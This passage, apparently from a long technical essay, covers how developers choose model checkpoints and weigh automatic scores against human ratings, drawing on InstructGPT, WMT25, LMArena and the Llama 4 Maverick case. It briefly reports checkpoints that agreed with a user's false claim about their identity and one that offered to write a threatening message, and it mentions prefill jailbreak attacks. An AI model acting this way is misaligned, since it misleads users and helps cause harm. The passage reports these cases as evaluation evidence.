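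In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) used this rule for a model that judges whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. They trained on 9,302 patient-trial pairs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 15 other patients. The rule suits this task because the model only chooses between two labels, so a low loss means it gives the right label a high probability. However, 15 patients are too few to measure small differences reliably. The version built on Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate on those patients than the version built on Qwen3.8-27B (79.0% to 77.9%), but less accurate on 50 new patients (81.0% to 81.8%).

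Validation loss is a poorer guide for open-ended writing, where many answers are good and the loss measures how well the checkpoint predicts one of them. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, and its writer chose an unusual synonym for the last. Checkpoint A gives a probability of 0.6 to each of the first nine tokens and 0.3 to the synonym. Checkpoint B has trained for longer and is more confident, giving 0.9 to each of the nine and 0.001 to the synonym. Their losses are

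$$L_A = \frac{9(0.511) + 1.204}{10} = 0.58, \qquad L_B = \frac{9(0.105) + 6.908}{10} = 0.79$$

The rule picks A. But if any other token in the first nine positions would be a mistake, sampling from these probabilities gets all nine right in 1% of attempts with A and 39% with B. Most of B's loss comes from the synonym, where B's most probable word may be just as good.

### When people preferred a checkpoint with a higher loss

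OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on example answers for 16 epochs (passes through the data). Validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but human preference ratings improved with more epochs, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was one that people liked less. The team instead chose a checkpoint by its score from a reward model, an automatic measure fitted to human judgements. That score also improved with more epochs.

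In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 selected examples. As training went on, perplexity on held-out answers rose, which normally suggests that a model is getting worse, but ChatGPT, as the judge, gave the model's own answers higher grades. The team picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, looking at answers to a small set of held-out prompts.

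InstructGPT is stronger evidence about human preference than LIMA, whose quality measurements came from an LLM judge. Both cases involve many passes over a small set of examples, which the model quickly starts to memorise. They provide little evidence about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Most of that text is new to the model, so validation loss tends to keep falling and is usually lowest near the end of the run.

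*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Tamil model for three epochs, after which validation loss could not separate the three checkpoints. An LLM judge favoured the first, rating 52 of its 100 replies usable, against 48 for the second and 45 for the third. But the first author, a native Tamil speaker, compared replies from the first and third without knowing which was which, and preferred the third on 17 of 30 prompts and the first on 8, with 5 ties. The team continued training from the third.

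An automatic score and a human evaluation ranked these checkpoints from one run in opposite orders, but this may well be chance. If the checkpoints were equally good, a difference as large as the judge's would arise about 14% of the time, and one as large as the author's about 11%.

A later Agaram run suggests that a rising loss is still worth investigating. Validation loss rose from 1.076 to 1.131 over the run's three epochs. The LLM judge rated the last checkpoint's chat replies above those of the model the team had already shown the public, but the checkpoint was much worse at translating English into Tamil, with a chrF score of 47.6 against 54.3. The team limited the next run to one and a half epochs and also gave translation a much larger share of the training examples, so the extra epochs may not have been the main cause of the weaker translation.

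### What a checkpoint becomes after further training

People rarely use a pretrained model directly, because developers fine-tune it first. The best checkpoint to keep from pretraining is therefore the one that will perform best after fine-tuning, but benchmark scores from before fine-tuning may not identify it.

*No Second Run* (2026) tests this with 23 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. The developers gave each one the same light fine-tuning on maths, science, code and following instructions, except that the 13 earlier checkpoints had two epochs and the ten later ones had one. They therefore ranked the two groups separately. They published both scores for every checkpoint, so agreement and regret can be calculated. The table uses the score after fine-tuning as the standard and excludes ties.

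| | 13 earlier checkpoints | 10 later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the two scores | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Pairs that the base score orders correctly | 80% | 68% |
| Final rank of the checkpoint with the best base score | 3rd | 6th |
| Regret from choosing that checkpoint | 0.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Pairs ordered correctly by always preferring the later checkpoint | 95% | 96% |

The rule in the last row ignores the scores and ranks later checkpoints higher. It orders pairs much better than the base score does, and it has no regret in either group because the last checkpoint was also the best after fine-tuning. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of training, the average base score stayed around 65 while the score after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9, so a developer who watched only the base scores might have ended the run too early.

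The developers did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so the order of two adjacent checkpoints means little. But random variation is unlikely to produce such a steady rise. A more serious problem is that the base score averages 22 benchmarks and the later score averages 13 different ones. The change of tests may explain some of the disagreement, and the base benchmarks may be less sensitive to what the model was still learning.

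However, the later checkpoint is not always the better choice. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on problems where a superficial pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one test, the model sees a series of solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a new sum that breaks the sequence. A model that continues the pattern instead of doing the arithmetic gets it wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

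Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint that did consistently well on such tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After they trained both on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust (53% against 21%) to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It even did better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and of the next stage.

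The GPQA gap could be partly chance. GPQA has 448 questions in its main version and 198 in its hardest subset. With one attempt per question, a gap of 6.5 points is about 2.1 standard errors on the main version or 1.4 on the subset, and somewhat more after accounting for both checkpoints answering the same questions. The result also comes from very few checkpoints of one model, and the tests used to pick them often give conflicting results. For example, results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints. A developer using slightly different tests might have picked another checkpoint.

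The two studies can both be right. In *No Second Run*, the fine-tuning covered several broad subjects, and the benchmarks probably tested similar abilities. Wen and colleagues trained on maths and tested on science, and also found that more pretraining improved results on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may improve later checkpoints more on the tasks it covers, while the ability to apply that learning to other tasks rises and falls during pretraining.

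Both studies compare automatic measures with each other, and neither had people judge the outputs. They show that the choice of measure can change which checkpoint looks best, but not which checkpoint people would prefer.

### When a score depends on the moment of testing

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much a comparison can depend on which checkpoint a developer tests. They trained models with and without a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, in 12 combinations of model size and training data. They compared the two versions in each combination twice, once using only the last checkpoint and once averaging over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

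On BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, the two methods ranked the versions differently in 6 of the 12 combinations. In one of these, the warm-up appeared to raise the score by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but lowered it by 0.3 points on average. On the average of ten other benchmarks, the two methods never ranked the versions differently.

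The BLiMP reversals happened only where the average difference was small. Six of the nine combinations with an average difference below one point reversed, and none of the three with a difference of at least 1.6 points did. These comparisons are between training recipes, and again between automatic scores, but they also matter for choosing a checkpoint. If a narrow benchmark score changes by two or three points from one checkpoint to the next, the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

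One remedy is to average each checkpoint's score with those of its neighbours and distrust any peak that the neighbours don't share. This works if the variation is random, but it would hide the sudden changes that Wen and colleagues found, which seem to be real properties of the checkpoints. The fall from 81% to 0% is far too large to be sampling error. A developer can distinguish random variation from real changes by testing the same checkpoint again on new questions of the same kind.

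### How Agaram's developers chose the release

The team behind *Agaram 2.5B* tried to settle the choice by writing a rule before the final round of training. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to meet three conditions:

- Its translation scores had to be no more than one chrF point below those of the preview model, which had served a four-day public trial.
- It had to pass every item in a set of 15 questions about its identity and 10 messages from people in crisis.
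- It had to call tools at least as accurately as the preview model.

Among the eligible checkpoints, the rule chose the earliest whose chat score was within two points of the best.

No checkpoint qualified. Every checkpoint from step 700 to the end of the run, at step 1,029, failed the same identity question. In that question, a user falsely said that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model, and the checkpoints agreed. The team waived the question, and step 700 became the finalist.

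Step 700 passed the remaining automatic checks. It produced exactly the right tool call on 16 of 25 prompts, compared with 14 for the preview model, and it translated better in both directions. A side-by-side reading of replies to 108 messages from the public trial found that some old failures were gone but some new ones had appeared. The paper describes this assessment as manual, but an AI assistant did the reading. No person rated the released model's replies on any large scale.

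The last test used 100 new prompts that the team had withheld from every model. An LLM judge compared step 700 with the preview model and with the last checkpoint of the earlier three-epoch run. To pass, step 700 had to lead each by at least 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. It led the preview model by 30 points (interval 14.5 to 45) but led the earlier run's checkpoint by only 3 points (interval −12.5 to 18.5), so it failed the test.

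The first author overruled two rules and released step 700, probably because of translation, where it scored 56.9 into Tamil and its closest rival scored 47.6. Most of the evidence for and against step 700 came from automatic scores, so this was not a case of human testers overruling them.

The rule's two-point margin also means little, because the judge's own grades varied by more than that. When the team had the judge grade the same 100 replies from the preview model four times, it found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. A wider margin would have picked the same checkpoint, since step 700 was the earliest that failed only the waived question. The choice among late checkpoints may hardly have mattered, because a direct comparison between step 700 and step 1,029 found no clear preference.

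The team had also used individual replies to make an earlier choice. The two candidates for the public preview were within 0.2 points of each other on every benchmark, and the judge preferred the first by 57 to 53, a lead that variation in the judge's verdicts could easily explain. But when asked for an anonymous threatening message, the second candidate offered to write one. The team chose the first. One reply is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves, but this one suggested a difference that the benchmark averages did not show.

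### Fixed rules and discretion

The main argument for a fixed rule is that a developer with many scores can nearly always find one that favours the checkpoint they already prefer. If two checkpoints are equally good and a developer compares them on ten unrelated measures, the preferred one will lead by at least two standard errors on at least one measure about 20% of the time. Choosing the measures and margins in advance prevents this.

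An early test of new training data for Agaram failed the condition that the team had set for continuing. The team revised the data and trained another round anyway. None of the four checkpoints saved from that round met the next requirement, which included getting 14 of 25 tool calls exactly right; each got 12.

But a rule covers only the faults its writers thought of, and a long list of conditions can reject nearly every checkpoint. A checkpoint that handled each of Agaram's 25 identity and crisis items correctly 97% of the time would pass all of them less than half the time. Every late Agaram checkpoint failed the same question, so bad luck does not explain the failures. The waiver therefore did not affect the choice among those checkpoints, but it did affect whether any of them was good enough to release, and the released model still has the fault.

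Discretion is safest when the remaining candidates are nearly tied on the measures the developer trusts, because a poor choice then makes little difference on those measures. Hands-on testing had this limited role for Paritok-4B, where the automatic scores were close, and for Olmo 3, where it kept a second candidate in contention. A written rule can allow for this by treating differences smaller than the measurement error as ties and specifying who will break them. It should also specify what happens if no checkpoint qualifies, so that the team doesn't have to decide which condition to drop after seeing which candidate would benefit.

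## When the human judgement is the weaker evidence

Selection regret is usually measured against human evaluation, but the human raters can be wrong when they disagree with a benchmark. Small samples and inconsistent raters add random error, which shrinks as more ratings are collected. Other faults bias the ratings in one direction, such as when raters can't recognise a mistranslation or simply like long answers. Collecting more of their ratings doesn't remove this bias, and it makes a wrong ranking look more certain.

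### Too few ratings

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many ratings a reliable translation ranking needs. Professional translators marked the errors in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, with three translators rating every segment (roughly a sentence). The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations from this data and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data. Reaching an average Kendall's tau of 0.9, or about one reversed pair in 20, took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Two checkpoints of one model may be closer in quality than these systems were, and ranking them would then take even more ratings.

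Human rankings also depend on which translators rate which systems. In Chinese to English, the most lenient of the six translators averaged 3.50 error points per segment and the strictest averaged 6.27. That gap is more than three times the 0.82-point difference between the best and worst machine systems. If the strict translator had rated only the best system and the lenient one only the worst, their order would probably have reversed. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each translator rate all ten versions of the same documents. They also found that, with 900 ratings, rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents ranked the systems more accurately than rating longer passages from fewer documents.

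### How far raters agree

At WMT25, all annotators for a given language also scored the same set of translations. Kocmi and colleagues used these scores to calculate the correlation between annotators. The last column below is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores in the official results, including human translations.

| Language pair | Correlation between annotators | Gap between best and worst |
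|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 0.17 | 9.3 |
| English to Chinese | 0.23 | 17.9 |
| English to Japanese | 0.28 | 21.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.35 | 12.8 |
| English to Russian | 0.36 | 27.2 |
| English to Italian | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| English to Estonian | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| English to Serbian | 0.57 | 52.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 0.64 | 10.5 |
| English to Icelandic | 0.69 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 93.2 |
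| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 77.6 |

Czech to German and English to Czech had only one annotator each, so nobody can say how far a second person would have agreed.

The correlations are a poor guide to the annotators' skill. The Chinese and Japanese annotators were professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating machine translation, and their agreement was among the lowest. The Arabic annotators came from a paid crowd, but half the Arabic systems scored close to zero, apparently for writing formal Arabic instead of Egyptian, so annotators who agreed on that one point would have had highly correlated scores. Agreement is generally higher where the systems differ more, although Ukrainian is a clear exception.

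Low agreement on single paragraphs doesn't make a ranking worthless, because averaging removes random error. If two raters' scores correlate at $r$, the average scores of two separate panels of $k$ raters should correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

A panel would need about 13 raters in Chinese but only two in Icelandic to reach 0.8 on individual paragraphs. A system's overall score also averages over nearly 200 paragraphs, which removes much of the remaining noise, but averaging doesn't correct a mistake that most of the annotators share.

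Code reviewers are inconsistent too. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejections may have other causes, because standards can change and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. But they may have recognised some changes as already merged, which would have raised the acceptance rate.

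Random errors like these make a real difference between models harder to detect. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of the changes that deserve merging and 10% of those that don't. If 50% of model A's changes and 40% of model B's deserve merging, the maintainers will accept about 39% of A's and 33% of B's. A's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6, and the developer needs nearly three times as many changes to detect it with the same confidence. With enough changes, the maintainers' decisions will still rank the models correctly, as long as they make the same kinds of error for both.

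### When a second evaluation disagrees

Repeating an evaluation with new people can reveal mistakes that the original raters shared. For the Serbian translations at WMT25, a machine translation researcher examined the annotators' work and found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some annotators had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in the Latin alphabet. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic, but the task had asked for Cyrillic. Annotators penalized these translations inconsistently, giving them scores from 10 to 90.

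The researcher then rated nine versions of 40 documents again. Claude 4 and ONLINE-B, an online translation service, did noticeably worse than in the official results. They scored about the same as UvA-MT, which wrote almost entirely in the Latin alphabet and which the official annotators had scored about 14 points lower. CUNI-SFT, another system that the annotators had marked down for its alphabet, stayed last. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed near the top on almost every measure, so a developer choosing the best system would probably have made the same choice.

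One person's ratings of 40 documents can't establish the correct ranking, especially when the researcher chose some of the systems because their official scores looked wrong. It was reasonable to penalise the wrong alphabet, but the instructions needed to specify the size of the penalty, since software can convert Serbian from one alphabet to the other with few errors.

The researcher also marked passages that sounded especially natural, which the official method didn't count. GemTrans, which was in the middle of the official ranking, had the most, at 5.67% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. When the researcher counted both these passages and the errors, GemTrans rose to about the level of GPT-4.1, which had led it by 11 points in the official scores. A publisher of novels and a publisher of safety manuals could reasonably want different rankings, so neither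 is simply wrong.

A repeat of a human evaluation sometimes contradicts the original almost completely. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examined three published human evaluations, each repeated twice by other teams under closely matched conditions. For each evaluation, one repeat agreed strongly with the original and the other did not.

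| What people judged | Correlation with the original, agreeing repeat | Correlation with the original, other repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of fact-checks | 1.00 | −0.54 |
| Summaries of meetings | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 0.93 | −0.57 |

In the basketball study, the original raters judged fixed-template reports the least coherent, but the raters in the contradicting repeat judged them the most coherent. Huidrom and Belz chose these cases because the repeats conflicted, so the cases don't show how often such conflicts happen. The comparison of fact-checks covered only three systems, which makes its correlations very unstable.

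Huidrom and Belz ran several groups of LLM judges on the same material. The judges' scores mostly matched the original human evaluation and the repeat that agreed with it, though less clearly on the grammar of the basketball reports. The researchers suspect that software errors affected two of the repeats that contradicted the original. A correlation near zero could mean that scores were attached to the wrong summaries, and a negative correlation could mean that the scoring program reversed their sign. A human evaluation can therefore produce wrong results even when the raters have done their work properly.

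The LLM judges are less useful for ranking similar systems. On the meeting summaries, all nine groups of judges correlated with the original raters at 0.89 or higher, but much of that correlation comes from the human-written summaries, which the judges and the raters both scored far above the rest. Among the six machine systems, the original raters put PGN(DALL) second, while eight of the nine groups of judges put it last. So a panel of LLM judges can't settle which of two good systems is better, though it may catch an error like a scrambled spreadsheet.

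### Professionals and crowds

The study by Freitag and colleagues showed that professional translators and crowd workers can rank the same systems differently. The translations came from the 2020 WMT competition, and both groups rated them on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked individual errors using MQM. The table shows how many pairs of systems, including human translations, each evaluation put in the same order as MQM, leaving out ties.

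| Evaluation | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, scale from 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 44 |
| Crowd workers, scale from 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Official WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

The two groups of professionals were different people using different methods, and they disagreed on only one pair out of 89. This is good evidence that their ranking reflects the translations rather than the quirks of one method. The crowd did well in German but little better than chance in Chinese to English, where it rated the output of THUNLP, a machine system, above both human translations. Both groups of professionals ranked THUNLP seventh of ten.

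Part of the difference is noise, since the professionals rated every segment three times and the crowd rated each only once. But noise doesn't explain why the crowd's average scores were so close together. In German, crowd workers gave the best translation 5.31 and the worst 4.85, while professionals gave the same two 5.16 and 3.32. The crowd seems to have missed errors that the professionals noticed. Crowd workers may also prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The professionals ranked one German human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine system, while the crowd ranked it fifth and the official WMT raters ranked it last.

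The official ratings did badly even in German, where the raters were researchers and translators, so a crowd's lack of skill can't be the whole problem. Those raters judged different documents for different systems, and less than one rating for every two segments remained after quality checks. In Chinese to English, the official ratings came from a crowd that compared each translation with a human reference instead of the source text.

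Almost all the automatic metrics from that year agreed with the professionals better than the official human ratings did. A developer who let those ratings overrule a metric would often have chosen the worse system. Freitag and colleagues cite a similar result from Mathur and co-authors (2020), who found that when professionals re-rated some WMT systems, the order changed and moved closer to the automatic scores. The results from 2020 don't apply to current metrics, several of which did poorly on the WMT25 translations. WMT has since adopted error marking for its human evaluations, which shows the study's influence but doesn't retest its finding about crowds.

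### How LMArena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known crowd ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and, according to Contrary Research, excludes any vote cast after the names appear.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face weaker opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating $R$ and assumes that

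$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, each gap is about 100 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe how well a model does against every opponent.

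The rating measures how often visitors choose a model's answers, and they can choose for any reason. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced a correction for style. It estimates how much votes depend on an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items, and adjusts the ratings accordingly. On difficult prompts, the correction brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with ChatGPT-4o for first place and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third. But the correction can remove a deserved advantage, since people may prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information.

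Critics of the site also say that visitors rarely check facts carefully. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The 52% figure is also unlikely to hold for all votes. Random votes would produce about 50% disagreement if there were no ties, yet Arena rankings of very different models agree well with other evaluations.

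### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users of the public version noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

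In an April 8 statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and added the public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, according to press reports. Meta had labelled the tested version as experimental, but anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded a different model.

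The evidence that voters rewarded style over substance in this case is mixed, though the case is often told as proof that they do. The experimental version's answers were longer and more engaging than the public version's, but the style correction moved it only from second to fifth, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder). Length and formatting therefore seem to explain little of the 30-place gap. The rest could come from emojis and tone, which the correction doesn't measure, or from better answers. Expert ratings of both versions could help separate these explanations.

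### Choosing the variant that voters like best

Developers can also use the votes to choose which variant to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, and 43 when they included the leaderboard for image tasks. They found 10 from Google between January and March 2025 and none from academic laboratories. LMArena did not require developers to publish the scores of the variants they discarded. Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

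*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of the effect of luck, in which the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. They do, and this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who can submit both copies and publish the better score benefits from chance.

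The two sides disagree about how much this raises a rating. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which disappears as new votes arrive. A rough check gives a similar figure. With 3,000 evenly divided votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high, or somewhat less if many votes are ties. The paper's simulation suggests much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena points out that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

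Real variants do differ, however. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. Their Arena scores were 1097 and 1059. The gap is just over two standard errors, so it is probably real and would probably persist with new votes. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing, since it helps developers find their best models. That is true if votes measure the quality the developer wants. But if 27 variants differ mainly in style, choosing the one with the most votes mainly selects for style, just as choosing translations by a metric selects for the metric's mistakes.

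Training on data from the site may have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an LLM judge grades Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would respond in the same way.

LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Private testing was common. In figures from April 2025, LMArena (2025) reported that it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 evaluations before release.

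The site has since changed its rules. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to list retired models publicly from June 2025 and to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model tested anonymously before release stayed preliminary until the model had enough new votes. A developer who wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address the mismatch in the Maverick case and most of the benefit from luck. But a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants privately and release the one that voters prefer.

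### Knowing which model is which

Raters who know where an answer came from may judge the source instead of the answer, as code reviewers seem to do with changes labelled as AI-generated. Testers inside a company may expect the newest checkpoint to be better, or may have worked on it themselves.

Hiding the models' names from raters is simple, but it doesn't always work. A model with a distinctive style, such as the experimental Maverick, is easy to recognise after a few answers. After raters have rated each answer, developers can ask them to guess which model wrote it. If the guesses are much better than chance, the raters' expectations may have affected the result.

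### When people should overrule a benchmark

A human evaluation deserves to overrule a benchmark if it has most of these features:

- The organisers hid the models' names and varied the order of the answers.
- The raters had the skill and time to find the errors that matter. For a translation, they could read the source text. For a factual answer, they could check the facts.
- The winner leads by at least two standard errors, and the raters judged both models on the same items.
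- A second group of raters, or the same group with new items, put the two models in the same order. High agreement on obviously bad answers doesn't count for much if the finalists are both good.
- The organisers wrote down beforehand what counted as better, including how to treat predictable problems such as the wrong alphabet.

The Icelandic results at WMT25 do well on this list. Paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience made 404 annotations per system on a defined scale, and their scores on the shared translations correlated at 0.69. They rated Gemini 14.4 points above Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had the best automatic scores, and that gap is far too large to be explained by an inconsistent rater. The Agaram blind comparison of two checkpoints does less well because only the author took part, reading 30 pairs of replies. A comparison that small can break a tie but shouldn't overturn a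 clear lead in automatic scores.

A missing feature matters only if it could have caused the reversal. Ordinary speakers can tell that a translation is in the wrong dialect, even if they would miss a subtle error in a legal contract. If people prefer a model that fails more unit tests, the developer should look at the failed tests before deciding which result to trust. The tests may be too strict, or may have caught a bug that the reviewers overlooked.

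## Combining automatic scores with a small human evaluation

Automatic scores are inexpensive to produce but often biased, and ratings from qualified people are usually too few to show which of two good candidates is better. Evaluators usually combine the two by using automatic scores to narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then having people choose from it.

### What a shortlist can miss

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints. Nine are equally good, and the tenth is better by one standard deviation of the automatic score's error. If the errors are normal and independent, and people always recognise the best checkpoint when they see it, these are the chances of releasing it:

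| What the developer does | Chance of releasing the best checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Releases the automatic winner | 34% |
| Has people review the top three | 65% |
| Has people review the top five | 82% |

Reviewing three checkpoints nearly doubles the chance of success, but about a third of the time the best one never reaches the reviewers.

If an automatic metric consistently gives a model low scores for something people want, a larger automatic test won't correct the error. At WMT25, a shortlist of the ten systems with the highest automatic scores would have left out Command A, which annotators ranked second for Egyptian Arabic.

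The human evaluation can't reveal this kind of mistake, because it covers only the shortlisted models. If people agree with the automatic score about which of those models is best, the measured selection regret is zero, even if a better model was left off the shortlist.

A developer can check for this by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the human evaluation. If a quarter of a large group of rejects were better than the shortlist's winner, five random picks would include at least one of them about 76% of the time. But they would find a single good model among 30 rejects only one time in six.

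### Letting human scores decide who gets more ratings

WMT (2026) changed its procedure and announced that people would evaluate every team's main entry except obviously broken systems. If far too many teams entered, the organisers might drop the worst of the unrestricted systems, but they would keep every entry in the category for open models under 20 billion parameters. They also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

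Rating every system equally would waste much of the annotators' time on systems with no chance of winning. The organisers therefore planned a form of dynamic sampling that, in WMT's description, "gradually samples weaker systems less and less". Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, analyse several methods of this kind and report that WMT26 used dynamic sampling in its live evaluation. Their main method works as follows:

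1. Annotators rate every model on the same first five items.
2. A program ranks the models by their average human score so far.
3. The program picks a model at random, with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank.
4. An annotator rates that model on the next item it hasn't yet had, from a list that is the same for all models.
5. The program updates the ranking and returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

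With 15 models, the current leader gets about 30% of the new ratings, the second model 15% and the last 2%, compared with 6.7% each under an equal split. All the models work through the same list, so any two share as many items as possible, which makes their comparison more precise.

The 1/rank rule follows from how much each mistake matters. Zouhar and colleagues measure success with a weighted Kendall's tau, in which the model at rank $k$ has weight $1/k^2$ and a pair's weight is the product of its two models' weights. Reversing first and second place therefore costs about 2,000 times as much as reversing ninth and tenth. If model $m$ has weight $\omega_m$ and receives $n_m$ ratings, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the total weighted uncertainty is

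$$\sum_m \frac{\omega_m \sigma^2}{n_m}$$

For a fixed number of ratings, this is smallest when $n_m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\omega_m}$, which here is $1/k$. The proof assumes that ratings are equally noisy for every model. This allocation minimises uncertainty about each model's average as a substitute for ranking errors, which are harder to minimise directly.

The rule also keeps assigning ratings to the leading model even when it is already far ahead. An alternative, confusion minimisation, accounts for the gaps between models. It estimates how certain the order of each pair is and assigns the next rating to the model where it would increase that certainty most.

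Zouhar and colleagues tested the methods on 37 WMT human evaluations from 2023 to 2025, which had 15 systems and 570 items on average. They compared the ranking from part of each evaluation's ratings with the ranking from all of them, and averaged the results over many budgets.

| How the ratings are allocated | Weighted tau | Ordinary tau |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| In proportion to 1/rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |
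| By confusion minimisation | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| By dropping the worst model in stages | 0.949 | 0.878 |

With the same number of ratings, the 1/rank rule cuts the weighted share of reversed pairs from 3.8% to about 2.5%. The ordinary tau is slightly lower because the weak systems get fewer ratings, but their order matters little to a developer choosing a model to release.

In the last row of the table, dropping models in stages works almost as well as sampling them less often, provided that human scores decide which ones to drop. So the main problem with the usual funnel is that it uses automatic scores to eliminate models. Reduced sampling still has the advantage that a model with an unlucky start keeps getting some ratings and can recover.

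Evaluators can also use automatic scores to choose which texts to rate, instead of which models. Zouhar and colleagues used MetricX to estimate how difficult each text was, and gave annotators the hardest texts first, allowing for how long each took to rate. This is a problem for models with few ratings, which are judged only on the hardest texts. To correct for it, they treated each score as the sum of the model's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise, and used the fitted values to fill in the missing ratings. The weighted tau for the 1/rank rule then rose to 0.962. A poor difficulty estimate would waste some of the annotators' time but could not exclude a model.

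These are simulations with past ratings. In a live evaluation, annotators see better translations as the sampling shifts towards the leaders, and they may become stricter. The paper also recommends the method for choosing checkpoints, but the real ratings in its tests all came from competition entries, which usually differ from each other more than checkpoints do.

### Making each rating cheaper

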